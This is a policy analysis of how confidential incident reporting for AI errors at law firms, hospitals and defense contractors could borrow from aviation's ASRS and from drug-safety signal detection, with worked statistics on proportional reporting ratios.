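Malpractice insurers have the best data for tracking AI errors at law firms, because they see mistakes in contracts and advice as well as in lawsuits. They also save money if they can warn clients early. Insurers have pooled data before, for a profile of malpractice claims that the ABA periodically publishes, sorted by area of law and type of error. A claim over an AI-invented precedent would fit the profile's category for failing to know or properly apply the law, but so would a claim over a lawyer's own ignorance. A field for whether AI contributed would separate the two, and another could record which model was used.

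An insurer mostly hears about mistakes that might cost it money, though, so it wouldn't learn about the associate who deleted the false case. Firms may also keep near misses to themselves if they expect reporting them to raise their premiums. Oregon is a promising exception. Its bar created a fund that has insured the state's privately practicing lawyers since 1978, largely at a flat rate, so one more report should add less to a firm's costs. But one state may have too few firms using the same model to reveal a rare defect.

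Bar associations are better placed to hear about near misses. Many run ethics hotlines that lawyers already call for confidential advice. A bar association that also disciplines lawyers would have to keep its hotline strictly separate from its disciplinary work. The ABA's model rules already exempt what lawyers learn in approved assistance programs, such as those for addiction, from the duty to report colleagues. A state could write a similar exemption for AI errors.

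### Could a report be used against the client or the firm?

Lawyers will object that a written report creates evidence. If the client in the contract dispute is still in court, a report that the firm's advice relied on an invented case would help the supplier. If the client later sues the firm, the client's new lawyers will ask for the same report. Federal law protects some reports of this kind in medicine, and aviation has its own protections, but law firms do not appear to have an equivalent.

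Courts have shown they will examine records of AI use. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling that the other side was entitled to the prompts an expert witness's team used to select documents, because those prompts were part of the basis for her opinions. That case concerned testimony, and an internal error report might be easier to keep private, but a cautious firm would still assume that an opponent may read it.

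Confidentiality is a strong objection to sharing a full account of what went wrong, but a much weaker one to sharing a few facts about the model. The duty of confidentiality allows lawyers to discuss a problem as a hypothetical if listeners are unlikely to work out the client or the situation. A note that "this version invented an appeal court decision in a contract memo" would usually pass that test. The note could include the invented case name so that other firms could search for it in their own files, but the firm should leave the name out if it points to an unusual dispute.

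Insurers could collect this information without the firm creating a new document, because they already hold the claim files. Their staff could record the model and the type of error, then publish only totals. They would have to ask for the model's name when a firm first gives notice, because claims often take years to settle and the firm may have deleted the logs and the model by then.

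## Confidential reporting on the aviation model

A law firm that fears a lawsuit has little reason to record an AI error, and hospitals, defense contractors and banks have similar worries. Pilots and airlines had them too. Since 1976, NASA has taken confidential reports from people in aviation, whom it has no power to punish. Designers of AI reporting systems often suggest copying this arrangement.

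### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport. The crew took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the hills there. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend and the unclear air traffic procedures that led to it.

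About six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They realized how low they had been only when they reviewed the chart on the ground. CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an issue of NASA's monthly safety newsletter, identifies the airline as United. The pilots reported the mistake to an internal program that United had started that January, which allowed anonymous reports and came with a promise not to punish the pilots who made them.

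NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) records that United shared the warning internally and also contacted staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, at the Dulles tower. The airline's representative believed afterwards that controllers would clear future flights for this approach closer to the airport and watch them on radar when they had time. The usual account, however, is that the warning never left United, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes it as "shared within company only".

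The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It concluded that it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA and sent its own crews a reminder to check minimum altitudes. There was no established way to send the same reminder to TWA's crews.

A careful hospital might handle a single wrong dose much the same way. But the misunderstanding behind the crash was widespread, and the FAA had known about it for several years. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act among the causes, so a channel between airlines would have solved only part of the problem. Witnesses also told investigators that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

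### How a report moves through ASRS

The FAA announced a national reporting program in the spring of 1975. It soon decided that more people would report if someone else received the reports, and in August it reached an agreement with NASA, which knows aviation but does not license pilots or fine airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the legal protection. NASA runs it as a trusted intermediary, meaning a body with no power to punish that receives reports, removes identifying details and publishes the lessons.

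Anyone may report to ASRS, which has separate forms for pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. For example, a pilot who misunderstands a clearance, descends too early and notices in time can describe the event on the form and put their name and contact details on a strip at the top.

Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. If a controller has reported the same event, they combine the two reports into one record. NASA then returns the time-stamped strip to the pilot, keeps no copy of it, removes other identifying details from the report and destroys the original. At first the report is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows who wrote it. After these steps, even NASA can't identify the pilot. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021),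 NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

If the analysts see a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. NASA issues Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database and prints extracts in its newsletter.

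NASA can't make anyone act on an alert. CALLBACK's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) quotes a controller on Teterboro airport in New Jersey, where small planes cross the path of landing jets, as saying, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." Neglected warnings can be deadly. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA already had data showing more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters there since October 2021.

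### What protection the reporter gets

The FAA does not ask NASA for reports and may not use them to penalize anyone, unless the reports concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.

If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar records, it can still pursue the case. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if:

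- the violation was accidental;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip provides that proof. The pilot avoids the penalty, though the FAA can still record the violation. Even so, pilots often file a report to qualify for this protection, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

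By its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to CALLBACK (2026). In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports, including 5,792 from airline and air taxi pilots and only 289 from mechanics. NASA issued 35 alerts that month, about one for every 340 reports.

That is slightly more than the 10,000 reports a month in the earlier example, where every AI problem had to be reported. NASA handles the volume by screening every report briefly and analyzing only some in full. An AI scheme could do the same, but it would need analysts who can recognize a serious report in five minutes, and few people yet have enough experience with AI failures to do that.

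### Compulsory reports in Europe and pooled flight data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes much of this reporting compulsory. Captains, controllers, ground handlers and people who build or maintain aircraft have 72 hours to report, usually to their employer, an event that may pose a significant safety risk. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. Every organization must also run a system for voluntary reports of events that don't have to be reported. National authorities share the reports through a central European database within 30 days of receiving them, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

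The aviation regulation covers events that would endanger people if nobody corrected them, so it includes near misses, which the EU's AI Act does not. An AI rule modeled on it would require the pharmacist or engineer who saw a wrong dose to report it, rather than the provider. This would suit isolated sites better, though far more people would have to learn the rule. Aviation law also lets small organizations share the work of handling reports. A similar provision for AI could help a clinic or small law firm that has nobody able to investigate a model.

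European law protects people who report incidents through what it calls a "just culture". Employers may not punish front-line staff for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but they may punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. States should not bring proceedings over an unintended breach they learned of only through a report, unless their criminal law requires it. Injured people can still sue. An employee who deliberately hides an event they had a duty to report loses the protection.

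Neither the American nor the European system catches an event that nobody noticed. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA and the airlines began in 2007, helps detect such events with data from the aircraft. Airlines pool their flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Under agreed limits, the FAA does not use the data for enforcement, no airline sees another's records, and a board from government and industry approves the studies. An airline can compare, for example, its own rate of unstable landing approaches with the average for all participants.

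Flight data include flights on which nothing went wrong, so analysts can calculate rates. Isolated AI sites could supply something similar fairly easily by counting how often staff use each model. ASIAS can also detect a landing approach that was too fast, even if the crew never reported it, because recorded speed and altitude can be compared with known limits. An AI log contains the model's answer but usually nothing to check it against.

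### Seven choices for a reporting scheme

Anyone building a reporting scheme for AI has to decide which parts of the aviation model to keep. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides, rail and health care, and sets out seven choices that any scheme involves. The table lists the options for each choice, what ASRS does, and a suggestion for isolated AI.

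| Choice | Options | ASRS | Suggestion for isolated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Mostly people who work in aviation, to NASA | Staff at the site, to a body that does not regulate it |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Mainly safety | Safety and rights, with attacks going to existing channels |
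| How far the risk has developed | Hazard; people exposed to the hazard; near miss; harm | Everything short of an accident | The same, with serious harm also reported under mandatory rules |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter | Everyone; only the recipient; nobody | Only NASA, then nobody | Only the recipient, with a way to make contact again |
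| What happens afterward | Sharing information; publication; audit; regulatory action | Alerts and publication | Warnings to known sites and public notices |

The policy goal largely determines the rest of a reporting system's design. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two usually call for opposite designs. If a regulator invites voluntary reports and then fines the people who send them, the reports will stop. An industry that wants both therefore often needs two systems.

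Most of the reports would probably concern near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Deciding who reports to whom is harder for AI than for aviation. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different occupations, which works because one agency oversees them all. Two isolated sites, such as a hospital and a bank, may share only a model, so a single entry point for reports seems better. The US Coast Guard runs one for chemical spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each report to the right agency.

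Even with a single entry point for reports, most people will take a problem to someone closer to them. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. At an isolated site, the closest contact is usually the IT help desk. ASRS already accepts copies of reports from organizations' internal systems, and an AI scheme could let help desks forward tickets in the same way.

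### A hospital engineer's report

Suppose a pharmacist catches the tenfold overdose from the earlier example and tells the engineer who maintains the hospital's local model. The engineer finds the table layout that the model misreads and reproduces the error with an invented letter.

The hospital could send this report to its Patient Safety Organization, but that body would not hear from a law firm or an insurer whose copy of the model misreads the same kind of table. An intermediary that covered every industry could connect the cases. The engineer would send it the model's fingerprint, the settings, the invented letter, the wrong summary and the right answer, none of which would concern a real patient.

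ASRS mainly protects the reporter's license, which would mean little to the engineer, who usually has none. The engineer is more likely to fear being blamed for choosing the model or setting it up badly, and the hospital may fear a lawsuit. The hospital would therefore have to promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes, and the law would have to keep the report out of court. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain their reports, though people do not always do what they say in surveys.

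By reporting a problem, the engineer could find out whether anyone else has seen it and whether there is a workaround. An intermediary could promise a first reply within NASA's five working days, and for a shared defect it would often have information to offer. In the earlier example, pharmacists at 200 sites catch about 180 wrong doses a month, so the intermediary would receive about 18 reports a month even if staff reported only one in ten. The engineer would also get a dated receipt, which could help the hospital show that it acted promptly but could also prove that it knew about the defect before a later patient was harmed.

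NASA gives up its means of contacting the reporter. An intermediary for AI incident reports would need to change this practice, because it may have to reach the engineer weeks later, when a second site reports the same fault or the developer publishes a fix. It could give each report a random code and post messages under that code for the engineer to read on a connected computer.

The intermediary also has to decide what to publish. NASA can hide a location when it needs to, and in one account of a near miss with a Boeing 747, its newsletter prints "ZZZ" in place of the airport. A model fingerprint is harder to withhold, because other sites need it to check whether they have the faulty version. But if the reporting hospital has retrained its model, nobody else has that exact file, so the fingerprint identifies the hospital. In that case the intermediary should publish only the name and version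 of the original model.

### A defense analyst's report

Suppose an analyst at the aircraft contractor in the earlier example finds that the maintenance assistant sometimes gives the wrong torque for a bolt. A mechanic checked the manual and used the right value, so the contractor probably has no duty to tell anyone.

If the network is classified, the analyst may be unable to send the details to a civilian body. The intermediary would need approved computers and staff with security clearances, and it would need to have no say over contracts. The National Security Agency has the widest view of these networks, but it can order agencies to change their systems, so contractors might not see it as harmless. MITRE may be a better candidate because it has experience with airlines' confidential data through ASIAS and runs a research center for the Defense Department.

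Unlike the engineer, the analyst has a security clearance, which is similar to a pilot's license in that many defense jobs require one. No reporting scheme could protect analysts who mishandle secrets, since that can be a crime, and ASRS does not cover crimes either. But the government could promise not to hold a report of an ordinary model error against the analyst when reviewing the clearance, or against the contractor when it bids for other work.

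The analyst would want to know whether another program has seen the same fault. With only 40 programs in the earlier example, a report could reveal its source even without the contractor's name. An intermediary could wait until a second program reports the fault, then release a single sentence about the model and the type of error. Waiting would be too slow for a fault that could bring down an aircraft, so someone with authority to release information would need to be on call.

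The contractor gains less than the analyst. It may avoid some rework if others report too, but its own report mainly helps competitors. C3RS, a confidential reporting system that NASA also runs for railroads, is a discouraging precedent. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined when government auditors looked in 2022. Wei and Heim report that some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

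### How AI users differ from pilots

Pilots report mistakes partly because the FAA may find out anyway. Radar records an aircraft's altitude, and a controller may report the same mistake. Staff who correct an AI's wrong answer on a closed network face almost no risk of being found out. Waiving penalties is a weak incentive when nobody expects to be penalized, so a reporting scheme for isolated AI would have to rely more on giving useful replies to people who report.

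Pilots and controllers also have a common vocabulary, and ASRS analysts sort reports into fixed categories. Wei and Heim note that AI has no agreed system for classifying incidents. Three hospitals might therefore describe the same AI fault as a hallucination, a formatting problem and a typing error. Even in aviation, the crew of Flight 514 died after misunderstanding a standard phrase. A form with fields for the input, the model's answer and the correct answer would avoid much of the difficulty, because analysts could then classify the faults themselves.

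A bigger difference is that a pilot can often see a near miss, while someone reading an AI summary may have no idea that it is wrong. Pilots can miss errors too. The United crew noticed their mistake only after landing, and could do so because they had a chart to check. Staff can likewise check a dose against the original letter or a torque value against the manual, but it is much harder to notice that a summary left out an allergy or that a credit model refused a good borrower. An intermediary receiving voluntary reports will therefore learn most about errors that staff can easily check, and it should not treat a lack of reports about other errors as evidence that they are rare.

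An AI fault can be easier to confirm than a near miss in aviation. NASA does not verify the reports it receives, and nobody can repeat a near miss under identical conditions. But an intermediary could download the same open-weight model, run the engineer's invented letter a few hundred times and see how often the dose changes. It could then test other versions and tell sites which ones have the fault. This would not work for a model retrained on secret data, and a long conversation is harder to reproduce than a single letter. For simple faults in public models, though, the intermediary could confirm a report within a day.

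The number of voluntary reports doesn't show how often incidents happen, in aviation or in AI. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but this 39% fall coincided with a collapse in air travel during the pandemic, so it doesn't show that flying became safer. Smaller changes are harder to explain. In a voluntary program for charter operators, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the foundation that runs the program, suggests that the season, better safety or less willingness to report could each explain the fall.

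Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" of voluntary reporting but doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and share little about their models, general-purpose AI can cause harm in almost any industry, and AI companies have almost none of the labor unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs. These objections apply mostly to schemes that depend on developers. For isolated AI, the hospital, bank or contractor would report rather than the developer, and some of their staff are unionized. A scheme would still have to cover many industries, and someone would have to pay for it. The FAA has an obvious reason to fund aviation reports, but no single agency has the same reason to fund reports from hospitals, banks and law firms.

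### Separating reports from liability

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has argued for separating reporting from liability. A person who reports their own mistake gives regulators and injured people evidence they might never have found. If that report can be used to fine or sue them, a cautious person will say nothing, and the authorities can neither penalize the mistake nor learn from it. It is better to use reports only for prevention and let courts establish fault from other evidence. The European Union adopted this principle in its aviation rules, under which the sole purpose of reporting is to prevent accidents.

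The main objection is that immunity weakens accountability. A careless hospital could report the same kind of error every month, collect a receipt each time and change nothing. Fear of consequences can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite research on laws that make US companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% under these laws, possibly because companies took more care. A scheme that only protects reporters loses that effect.

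Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful apart from the law, because they are on the aircraft. When a hospital's model gets a dose wrong, a patient bears the harm. Giving immunity to organizations that use AI is therefore riskier than giving it to individual pilots.

The aviation model addresses the objection by protecting the report and leaving the event open to investigation. The FAA can use radar data, the NTSB investigates accidents, and injured passengers can sue. This answer is weaker for isolated AI because there may be no other evidence. If a hospital deletes its chat logs after 30 days, the protected report could be the only record that a model caused an overdose, and the patient's lawyers could not obtain it. Protection leaves the patient no worse off only if, without it, the hospital would have written neither the report nor an ordinary record of the overdose.

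A reasonable compromise would let a site keep its protection only if it saved the relevant logs and model files separately from the report, where a court could still obtain them, and told anyone the error had harmed. Near misses need fewer conditions because they harm no one, and Wei and Heim find broad agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

The FAA's waiver also excludes anyone found in violation during the previous five years. That rule would be too harsh for a hospital, which might honestly report a dozen different model errors in a year. It would make more sense to withdraw protection when a site knows about a particular fault and has a workaround, but keeps using the model for the same task without applying it.

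## Finding a harmful pattern in pooled reports with drug safety methods

An intermediary that collects thousands of AI reports has to work out which ones describe the same defect. Drug regulators do this through pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval. Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before selling it, so they can easily miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. Doctors and patients then see it one case at a time after the drug is on sale, as hospitals do with the misplaced decimal point. Regulators search their reports for a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a new harm. A signal warrants investigation but doesn't prove a cause.

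### What a usable report contains

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) brought updated international rules on drug reports into effect in March 2026. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets four minimum requirements for a valid case:

- an adverse event, or another observation such as a medication error;
- at least one suspect medicine;
- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter.

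"Identifiable" only means that there is evidence the person exists. A patient's age or sex is enough, and reporters may withhold their names. Some countries also require reports of errors caught before they reached a patient, and these reports don't need an identifiable patient. A closed site could meet all four requirements without naming anyone.

The US rule, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires more detail. Most of the fields it requires have a reasonable equivalent for AI.

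| Drug report | AI report |
|---|---|
| Medicine and lot number | Model fingerprint, plus the original model if the site retrained it |
| Dose, frequency and reason for use | Settings, instructions and task |
| Other medicines the patient took | Documents the system searched and other software involved |
| Patient | Affected person, or nobody for a near miss |
| Reporter | Staff member, known only to the intermediary |
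| Adverse event | The wrong output and what it led to |
| Whether the event stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and came back when they restarted it | Whether the error disappears with another version and comes back with the first |

Of the concepts borrowed from drug safety, dose fits AI models least well. A larger dose of a drug usually carries more risk, but a model's settings can't be ranked by risk in the same way, and the task often matters more than the settings. For example, a model's tendency to misread drug doses does no harm in an office that never handles them.

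The rule of one patient per report also fits software badly. Under the EMA guideline, a statement that "twenty patients" had a reaction doesn't count as a case until someone can identify each patient. A bank whose credit model wrongly refused 400 people would have to file 400 reports or none. An AI scheme could accept one report with a count if it also recorded the site. Analysts could then distinguish 400 errors at one bank from 400 errors spread across 25 banks, which are much better evidence of a shared defect.

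### A shared vocabulary

People describe the same side effect in different words, so drug databases translate their descriptions into standard terms from a dictionary called MedDRA. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes the dictionary's five levels, which run from very specific terms up to organ systems. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, also uses a standard dictionary of products, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*.

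AI has no such dictionary for errors or for products. If hospitals file 12 wrong-dose reports under three different labels, an analyst may find four under each and see nothing unusual. A simple AI dictionary could place "decimal point moved" under "wrong dose", and "wrong dose" under "wrong number", so that analysts could count at whichever level showed a pattern. For products, fingerprints would identify exact copies of a model, but someone would also have to record which models are retrained versions of which others.

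Software could do some of the coding. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that language models were better at extracting and classifying events than at open-ended medical reasoning. The models often raised false alarms, and most of the studies used old data or benchmarks, so the review supports using the models only under human supervision. An intermediary should avoid coding reports with the same model the reports are about, since a model that misreads 0.5 as 5 may make the same mistake when it reads the report.

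### Company deadlines and the two big databases

Drug companies collect many of the reports. Under the US rule, a company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is serious and unexpected, meaning not listed on the drug's label. It reports all other events every three months for the first three years after approval, then once a year. It must search the scientific literature for cases as well as review the reports it receives, and it must keep its records for ten years, compared with 30 days for the chat logs at the Bonn hospital. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report. A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm.

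US reports now go into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched on March 11, 2026 to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year. For drugs, AEMS is the new name of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA planned to move MAUDE, its database for medical devices, into AEMS that May. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32,815,201 drug reports in AEMS on launch day.

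VigiBase is larger, with 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains it for a WHO program that began in 1968, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects.

Such totals depend on how researchers extract the records and whether they remove duplicates. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 26.3 million reports in FAERS, 6.5 million fewer than Lakhan found ten weeks later. The FDA receives only about 2 million drug reports a year, too few to explain the gap, so the two studies must have extracted the records differently. After Panajotovikj and Mestres removed duplicates, FAERS had 20.3 million reports and VigiBase had 39.5 million, with about 11.1 million in both.

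### Twelve wrong doses

Neither database records how many people took each drug, so analysts can't calculate how often a drug does harm. Instead, they compare the drug's reports with those for other drugs and investigate any kind of event that makes up an unusually large share.

Suppose an intermediary has 300 reports about Model A, 12 of which concern wrong doses. It has 3,000 reports about all other models, and 30 of those concern wrong doses.

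| | Wrong dose | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 (*a*) | 288 (*b*) | 300 |
| All other models | 30 (*c*) | 2,970 (*d*) | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = 4% ÷ 1% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead, meaning wrong-dose reports divided by other reports:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*) = (12 × 2,970) ÷ (288 × 30) ≈ 4.1

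The two ratios are close when the event makes up a small share of reports. With only 12 cases, the odds ratio could be off by a factor of two. Its 95% interval is about 2.1 to 8.1, which analysts get by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96*s*), where *s* = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*) ≈ 0.35.

The chi-squared statistic measures how far the table is from what one would expect if the model made no difference. In that case, Model A would have about 3.8 wrong-dose reports instead of 12. With *n* as the total of 3,300 reports and a standard correction for small counts, the formula is:

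χ² = *n* × (|*ad* − *bc*| − *n*/2)² ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] ≈ 17

EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft, leaves out the correction, which gives 19.5.

The best-known thresholds, from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), are at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Model A meets all three. Panajotovikj and Mestres instead require five reports and a 95% interval for the PRR that lies wholly above 1, and Model A meets these criteria too. According to the EMA draft, no threshold is the right one, because a low one produces false alarms and a high one misses real harms.

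### Why a signal doesn't prove a cause

Evans and colleagues tried their thresholds on 15 new drugs with many reports in Britain and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further investigation. A reporting scheme for AI would have no list of known faults at first, so its analysts would have to investigate many signals that a drug regulator could dismiss at once.

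The 13% have a close parallel in AI. Suppose all 300 reports about Model A come from hospitals, but 2,250 of the 3,000 reports about other models come from banks and law firms, which don't handle doses. Among the 750 hospital reports about other models, 30 wrong doses make up 4%, the same share as for Model A. Comparing only hospital reports lowers the PRR from 4.0 to 1.0, so Model A looked dangerous only because all its reports came from hospitals. Analysts should compare models within one task wherever they have enough reports.

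Even the safer model can have a high PRR. If Model A had 5 million uses and the others had 10 million, Model A would have 2.4 wrong-dose reports per million uses and the others would have 3. Model A's PRR would still be 4.0, because it has few reports about anything else.

Chance also produces signals when analysts make many comparisons. With 50 models and 40 kinds of error, they would test 2,000 pairs. Even if no model were worse than any other, roughly 50 pairs could have a 95% interval above 1.

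These limits matter less for open-weight models, because an intermediary can try to reproduce a reported error on its own copy of the model, while checking a suspicion about a drug can take a study of thousands of patients. It therefore makes sense to set low thresholds for flagging a pattern and to test many of the suspected patterns.

### What can hide a defect or invent one

Many reports will not name an exact version, just as more than half of the Chinese hospitals' announcements did not. Suppose the name "Model A" covers four versions with 300 reports each, and only one version has the defect. Together they have 21 wrong-dose reports among 1,200, or 1.75%, against 1% for the remaining models. The three versions without the defect lower the combined rate, so the PRR is only 1.75, which is below the threshold, and the defect is not flagged.

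Splitting versions too finely is just as bad, because a retrained model's unique fingerprint will almost never appear in three reports. Analysts need to count reports both by fingerprint and by original model.

Even with perfect labels, a defect that most models share won't stand out, since the method only finds models that are worse than the rest. The EMA draft warns of a related problem called masking, in which one product's reports hide a pattern in another's. If a very faulty Model B added 200 reports to the pool, half of them about wrong doses, the share of wrong-dose reports among "all other models" would rise to 4.1% and Model A's PRR would fall to about 1. Analysts can recalculate without Model B's reports once they know about the problem.

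Duplicates can instead create a signal that the underlying events don't support. If a nurse and a pharmacist both report the same six overdoses, Model A's 12 reports describe only six events. Without the copies, the PRR is still 2.0 but chi-squared is only 1.8, so the figures no longer meet the criteria for a signal. The international guideline lists this kind of double reporting as a common cause of duplicates. AI reports could be easier to match than drug reports if each included the time of the answer and the fingerprint, though sites would have to keep those records.

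Most cases are never reported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. If the same were true of wrong doses, Model A's 12 reports would represent about 200 events. Under-reporting delays detection, but it doesn't distort the ratio if it affects all models and all errors equally. In practice it is uneven. If Model A's users stopped reporting trivial problems, its total number of reports might fall from 300 to 150, and its PRR would double to 8.0 with no increase in wrong doses.

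Publicity can create a false signal. Suppose Model A has no defect, and 3 of its 300 reports describe wrong doses. A newspaper covers one of them, and staff become four times as likely to report wrong doses from that model. It now has 12 wrong-dose reports among 309, and a PRR of 3.9. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. By Lakhan's count, the FDA has 356,186 reports about Zantac, a heartburn drug that left the US market in 2020 and then became the subject of mass lawsuits, compared with 289,723 about metformin, one of the most common diabetes drugs. Lakhan doesn't explain the Zantac figure, but litigation seems a likely cause.

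Software also changes faster than drugs. In the earlier example of 200 sites, a defect causes 20 harms a month. If staff report 6% of them, the intermediary needs about two and a half months to collect three reports. If only a quarter of the sites run the faulty version, it needs ten months, and many sites may have replaced the model by then. Slow updates on air-gapped networks help here, because a version stays in use long enough for reports to build up and for a warning after ten months to still potentially prevent harm.

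### Two drugs, two outcomes

IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained* lists cisapride and rofecoxib among the prominent drug withdrawals of the early 2000s. Adverse event reports did much more to expose the harm from cisapride than the harm from rofecoxib.

Cisapride, a drug for severe heartburn, could disturb the heart's rhythm, especially when taken with certain other medicines. By the end of 1999 the FDA had received 341 reports of such disturbances, including 80 deaths, and the manufacturer stopped ordinary US sales in 2000. Dangerous rhythm disturbances are rare and unexpected in people being treated for heartburn, so doctors had good reason to suspect the drug.

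Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as the painkiller Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many users were older people with arthritis, and heart attacks are common at that age, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. A trial in 2000 raised the concern, but Merck withdrew the drug only in 2004, after another trial, with about 2,600 people, found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those on a placebo. Millions of people had used it by then.

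A tenfold overdose that someone can trace to an AI summary is more like the cisapride cases, while a summary that leaves out an allergy is more like a heart attack on rofecoxib, because tired doctors leave out allergies too and nobody will suspect the model. More reports would probably not solve this problem. Someone would have to compare the model's summaries with doctors' summaries of the same letters, as Merck's trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo.

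### Estimating harm and use separately

Reports alone can't give a rate. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, visitors to the AEMS website must therefore acknowledge a warning that its data cannot establish how often events happen or be used to compare products. For drugs, researchers can also use prescription and insurance records, including the FDA's Sentinel network, but there is usually nothing similar for AI.

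*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown. Analysts start with a precise question of the form "Among [these people or cases] that [face this risk], how many [harms] per [period]?" They answer it with direct measurements if these exist, otherwise with a combination of indirect sources, and failing that with experts' estimates. If the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, they give no answer.

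The result is one of four labels. A harm is "escalating" if use and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising while harm per use falls. It is "concentrating" if use is falling while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both are falling.

Their main example is about Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The researchers count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whatever happened afterwards.

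| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, but the average conversation became safer, so the label is "mitigating". A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave that label a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". News-based databases would have been almost useless for this purpose, because the researchers found only one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025 in the OECD's monitor after removing duplicates and general articles.

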